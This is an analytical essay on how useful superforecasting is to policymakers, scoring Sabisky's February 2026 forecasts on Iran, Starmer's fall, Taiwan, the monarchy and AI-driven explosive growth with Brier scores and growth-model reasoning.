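Even an excellent forecaster supplies only part of what a minister needs. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the tournaments showed that ordinary people could match or perhaps beat experts in some fields. But he says the researchers did not look at how well these people explained their forecasts. A policymaker finds it hard to act on an unexplained number from strangers on the internet, and much easier to act on an analyst's account of what is driving events. Karger thinks there is less evidence so far that crowd forecasts are useful to governments than that they are accurate.

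An explanation matters because a minister usually wants to change the outcome. A forecaster might correctly give a 70% chance of a hospital strike by looking at how often similar disputes have ended in one. The minister also needs to know which concession would prevent it, and that requires someone who understands the union. Tetlock told Dunn that good prediction and good explanation don't always go together. He gave the examples of astronomers, who predicted the positions of the stars for centuries while explaining them in ways that now seem absurd, and geophysicists, who understand plate tectonics well but often fail to predict earthquakes. He expects better explanations to produce better predictions in the long run, but a political adviser rarely has that much time.

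Many policies also have effects decades away, and tournament scores are a weak guide to those effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the dangers facing humanity by 2100. The most accurate participants did not lean towards either the optimists or the pessimists.

A good forecasting score also doesn't make anyone better qualified to make value judgments. The Labour peer Andrew Adonis, a former head of the No 10 policy unit, read Tetlock after the resignation and came to believe that government should use superforecasting more. He called the method "ideologically neutral" in *Superforecasting can be a tremendously useful tool*, but still objected to the appointment because of Sabisky's politics. These positions are consistent. In 2016 Sabisky had told McInerney that the benefits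 of giving children a supposedly brain-enhancing drug were "probably worth a dead kid once a year". A good forecaster could help to estimate how many children the drug would kill and how much the others would gain, but whether the gain is worth the deaths is a moral question.

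## The February 2026 forecasts: Iran, Starmer, Taiwan and AI-driven growth

Ten years after the McInerney interview, Sabisky did put numbers on his predictions on the podcast Odds and Ends. He made the forecasts on 20 February 2026, and the episode came out on 4 March. No public transcript appears to give his reasons, so outsiders can check what his numbers implied and how the forecasts turned out, but not how he arrived at them.

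The table gives the main forecasts as they stood in early December 2026, with Brier scores for those that have resolved. Sabisky did not state the percentages for Starmer's successor and for Taiwan, so these are calculated by subtracting his figures for other outcomes from 100%.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US attacks Iran by the end of March 2026 | 73% | Yes, 28 February | 0.15 |
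| US attacks Iran by the end of 2026 | 82% | Yes, the same attack | 0.06 |
| Keir Starmer out by the end of 2026 | 77% | Yes, July | 0.11 |
| Starmer's successor is someone Sabisky did not name | 15–30% | Yes, Andy Burnham | 0.98–1.45 |
| Kamala Harris is the next Democratic presidential nominee | 30% (45–50% in the known field) | Open | – |
| China blockades Taiwan by 2045 without invading | 6–13% | Open | – |
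| A year of AI-driven explosive growth before 2050 | Far below 1% | Open | – |

### Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran eight days after Sabisky made his forecasts. President Trump described the strikes as "major combat operations", according to Semafor's *US, Israel launch strikes on Iran as nuclear talks falter* (2026), so they clearly amounted to an attack.

The two Iran forecasts count as one success, because an attack by the end of March is also an attack by the end of the year. The attack happened before the episode was released, so listeners have to take the recording date on trust. Nothing suggests the date is wrong, but a forecast is stronger evidence if it is published before the event.

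Together, the two numbers show when Sabisky expected an attack. If March had ended without one, the chance of an attack in the rest of the year would have been

(0.82 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73) = 0.33

or one in three. That is a steep drop. Spread evenly over the days, his figures put the risk at about 3.3% a day until the end of March and 0.15% a day after that. Whatever his reasons, he was forecasting an attack that would come soon or probably not come in 2026 at all.

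The betting markets also expected an attack, with less confidence. On 18 February, Polymarket put the chance of a strike at 60% by the end of March and 75% by the end of December, according to MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* (2026). The next day Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to agree a nuclear deal. Asianet Newsable's *Will US Strike Iran Anytime Soon Given Trump's 10-Day Window* (2026) reports that on 20 February, the day of Sabisky's forecast, Polymarket put the chance at 50% by 15 March and 76% by the end of the year. A consistent price for the end of March would have been between those two, so Sabisky's 73% was near the top of the range.

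(Reported market prices are not always consistent. Asianet Newsable also has traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, giving a nuclear deal a 27% chance before April and a 16% chance before August. Any deal before April is also a deal before August, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

The 60% price would have scored 0.32, about twice Sabisky's error, but one event is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. Someone who had thought 73% and 60% equally likely to be the right number should, after the attack, put the chance that it was 73% at 73 ÷ (73 + 60), or 55%.

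### Starmer, Harris and candidates outside the field

Starmer announced in June that he would resign, and Burnham replaced him as prime minister on 20 July (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). Sabisky's 77% forecast therefore scores 0.11. It would have scored 1.19 if Starmer had stayed in office until the new year.

"Out" could mean that Starmer had announced his resignation, stopped being party leader or stopped being prime minister. All three had happened by the end of July, so the wording makes no difference to a year-end forecast. It would have mattered for a deadline of 30 June, when he had announced his resignation but was still prime minister. A market listed in Accrue's *Starmer out by December 31, 2026?* pays out if he stops being prime minister for any length of time before the deadline, or if his departure is announced by then, whenever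 it takes effect.

It is hard to say whether Sabisky's 77% was better than the betting odds at the time. On 4 February the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds that implied a 71% chance of Starmer being replaced as Labour leader in 2026, according to The London Economic (2026). Bookmakers' implied probabilities add up to more than 100% because they include a profit margin, and removing it lowers the figure to about 64%. However, the crisis over Peter Mandelson's links with Jeffrey Epstein was just breaking. MNI's *Brief Respite For PM As Parliament Enters Recess* (2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a departure by 30 June rose from 22% on 4 February to 69% on the 9th, then fell to 39% on the 12th. On 20 February, a fair price for Starmer being replaced by the end of the year may well have been higher than 64%, and therefore close to Sabisky's forecast.

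He did worse on the succession. His figures for the candidates he named left 15–30% for everybody else, including Burnham. Treated as a yes/no forecast that the successor would come from outside his list, this scores between 0.98 and 1.45. Adding it to the other three resolved forecasts raises their average from 0.11 to between 0.32 and 0.44. Scoring each candidate separately would give him a better score, because he spread his probability over several people.

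Burnham was not an obvious choice in February. He was mayor of Greater Manchester, not an MP, and The Independent's *Andy Burnham latest* reported that Labour's ruling committee had voted 8–1 in January against letting him stand in a by-election. Even so, London Loves Business' *Oddschecker* (2026) listed him at 6/1 on 9 February, joint third behind Angela Rayner and Wes Streeting. Those odds imply a 14% chance, or about 11% without the bookmakers' margin. By the day of Sabisky's forecast, he had dropped out of the top six in the odds in London Loves Business' *John Healey most backed for Labour leader* (2026).

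A low figure was reasonable because a seat had to fall vacant, the party had to let Burnham stand, and he had to win both the by-election and the leadership. If each of these four steps had a 60% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence had a 13% chance. Burnham did win the seat of Makerfield in June and signalled that he would use it to challenge Starmer, according to Ha and Lawless (2026) in *Starmer plans to take on rival Burnham*. Sabisky's 15–30% covered Burnham and every other outsider, so his probability for Burnham himself was presumably well below 30%.

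His Harris forecast allows for outsiders more openly. He gave her 30% overall, but 45–50% in the field as it was then known. Let f be the chance that the field stays the same. Even if she had no hope at all in a changed field, f could be at most

0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67

so the chance of a change is at least one in three. With the 50% figure it is at least 40%. If she would still have a 10% chance in a changed field, the two figures imply a 43% or 50% chance of change. A change could mean that a strong new candidate enters, that a rival withdraws, or that Harris herself decides not to run. Those are very different events, and a forecaster who gave each its own probability would be easier to check before the Democrats choose their candidate in 2028.

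### Taiwan and the monarchy by 2045

Sabisky also made forecasts about Taiwan and the British monarchy for 2045. His Taiwan figures imply about a 6–13% chance of a blockade that does not lead to an invasion. A blockade that led to one would count as an invasion.

The nearest comparable forecast covers only six months. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a crowd of forecasters in December 2025 gave a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within that time. If the risk stayed at 1% in every half-year, it would add up to about 33% over 20 years. But the 1% is rounded, and a true figure of 0.5% would give 18% over 20 years, while 1.5% would give 45%. Nobody can reliably tell those two half-yearly risks apart, yet the lower one makes a war or blockade by 2045 unlikely and the higher one makes it nearly an even bet. The risk also won't stay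 constant, because it depends on who governs in Beijing, Taipei and Washington.

"Blockade" needs a definition too. Chinese forces already practise blockades in exercises around Taiwan, and China could use its coastguard to inspect ships without calling it a blockade. A usable question would include a threshold, such as how many ships China has to stop or for how many days.

England has abolished its monarchy once since 1066, in 1649, which suggests about a 2% chance of abolition in any 20 years. A second estimate uses the roughly ten European monarchies that have survived since Greece voted to remove its king in 1974. Over fifty years, they add up to about 500 years of monarchy without an abolition. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, then gives about a 4% chance over 20 years. The two methods roughly agree, though neither accounts for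 how British opinion might change under a new king.

Nobody can score these forecasts for nearly two decades. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that waiting for outcomes is the main thing that has held forecasting back. One substitute for waiting is to check whether forecasters agree. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that people would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, and a rival company's system gave 8.8%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two systems trained on much the same text could easily share a mistake, and so could two superforecasters who start from the same base rate.

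Direct evidence about forecasts this long is rare. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. The Taiwan question is more like the one about borders. Sabisky's success with Iran over eight days is weak evidence about the accuracy of his forecasts for 2045.

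### Explosive growth before 2050

Sabisky put the chance of a year of AI-driven explosive growth before 2050 far below 1%. The question did not say whose GDP had to grow, and a figure that low is only plausible for the world or a large economy. Researchers usually define explosive growth as growth of 30% or more in world output. Single countries sometimes grow that fast for reasons unrelated to AI. Guyana's economy grew by about 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil, and Ireland's grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there on paper. If a leading AI company did this in a small enough country, that country could have a year of "AI-driven explosive growth" with no change in daily life.

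The historical record seems to support Sabisky. The world economy has grown by 3% or 4% in a typical year since 1950 and has never come near 10%, but it is hard to turn this record into a probability. Laplace's rule, applied to 75 years without explosive growth, gives a 24% chance of at least one explosive year in the next 24. The estimate would fall to 1% only after almost 2,400 years without explosive growth. The rule is too cautious because it ignores how steady growth has been. Treating annual growth as a bell curve makes the probability practically zero, since a 30% year would be more than ten standard deviations above the average. But this assumes that the economy will keep working as it has since 1950, which people who expect explosive growth deny.

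They can also point out that, for most of the past few thousand years, the world economy grew by a small fraction of 1% a year. Someone in 1700 who used those centuries as a base rate would have ruled out the growth that followed. A rise in annual growth from 3% to 30% would be another tenfold jump.

Their main argument concerns labour. An economy's stock of capital, meaning its machines, buildings and equipment, grows at roughly

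g = s × (Y ÷ K) − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, Y ÷ K is the output each unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose that the world invests 27% of its output, that each dollar of capital produces 30 cents a year and that 5% of capital wears out. Growth is then about 3%, close to the real figure. Building more machines cannot raise it for long, because there are only so many workers to use them, and each extra machine adds less than the last.

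If AI systems and robots could do all the work that people do, that limit would disappear. A factory could build its own workforce, and the profits could pay for more factories. By the formula, 30% growth at the same rate of investment would require each dollar of capital to produce about $1.30 a year instead of 30 cents, or about $1.85 if the machines wore out in five years, as computer chips might. So the machines would need to earn back their cost in well under a year. AI could make this easier by also doing research, since each improvement in technology would raise output per machine and pay for more research.

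The research group Epoch AI built much of this reasoning into GATE, a 2025 economic model in which computing power automates more and more tasks and the extra output pays for more computing power. With the model's default settings, world economic growth far exceeds any on record. This result depends on the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

The main objection is that some tasks will hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call these "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). However productive the automated tasks become, output still depends on the ones that people do. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnosis still needs people to build a new operating theatre and a planning authority to approve it. Jones and Tonetti project from the history of automation in American industries that growth will speed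 up, but only slowly over many decades.

This objection is strong, but it supports Sabisky's forecast less than it seems to. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at no cost, and people have to do the other 10% in fixed proportion. If everyone moved into that 10%, output could rise at most tenfold. A tenfold rise is 9.6% growth a year over 25 years, but 33% a year over eight. The forecast fails if there is even one explosive year, so weak links would have to slow growth as well as limit the total rise in output. They probably would, because it takes time to build power stations, retrain workers and change laws, but that is much weaker than 99% confidence.

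Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by the early 2040s. To keep the overall probability of explosive growth below 1%, the chance that such AI leads to even one year of it must be below 2%. If the chance of such AI is only 10%, the chance that it leads to explosive growth can be up to 10%. Sabisky may have been very doubtful that AI would get this far, or very sure that it would not transform the economy, but a forecast far below 1% requires great confidence on at least one of these points. Given how badly superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, a few per cent would be easier to defend.

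Even in 2050, the Brier score will be a poor measure of his forecast. If there has been no explosive growth, a forecast of 1% will score 0.0002 and one of 0.1% will score 0.000002, both nearly zero. If there has been, they will score 1.96 and almost 2. Yet the second forecast treats explosive growth as ten times less likely, which is a big difference to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for it. A logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate the two forecasts clearly, but only if explosive growth came.

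### The question about Chinese AI models

An attempt on the podcast to frame a question about Chinese AI models failed, so there is no forecast to score. A question such as "Will China have the best AI model by the end of 2027?" would be hard to resolve, because the best model for writing software may not be the best for medical advice. Companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves, leaving outsiders to compare only the released ones. It would also be unclear whether a model counts as Chinese if a firm in Singapore trained it with Chinese staff on American chips.

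A forecaster can avoid these problems by asking about a specific measure, such as whether a company headquartered in mainland China will be first on a particular public leaderboard on 31 December 2027. But developers can tune a model to do well on a leaderboard, and by then the test may be too easy to separate the top models, so a forecaster could correctly predict the leaderboard and still be wrong about which country was ahead.

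It would help to ask several narrow questions, such as one about a coding test, one about a science test, and one about how many months pass before a Chinese company matches a particular American release. A forecaster who did well on all three would probably understand the competition. Someone would still have to judge how much each test matters.
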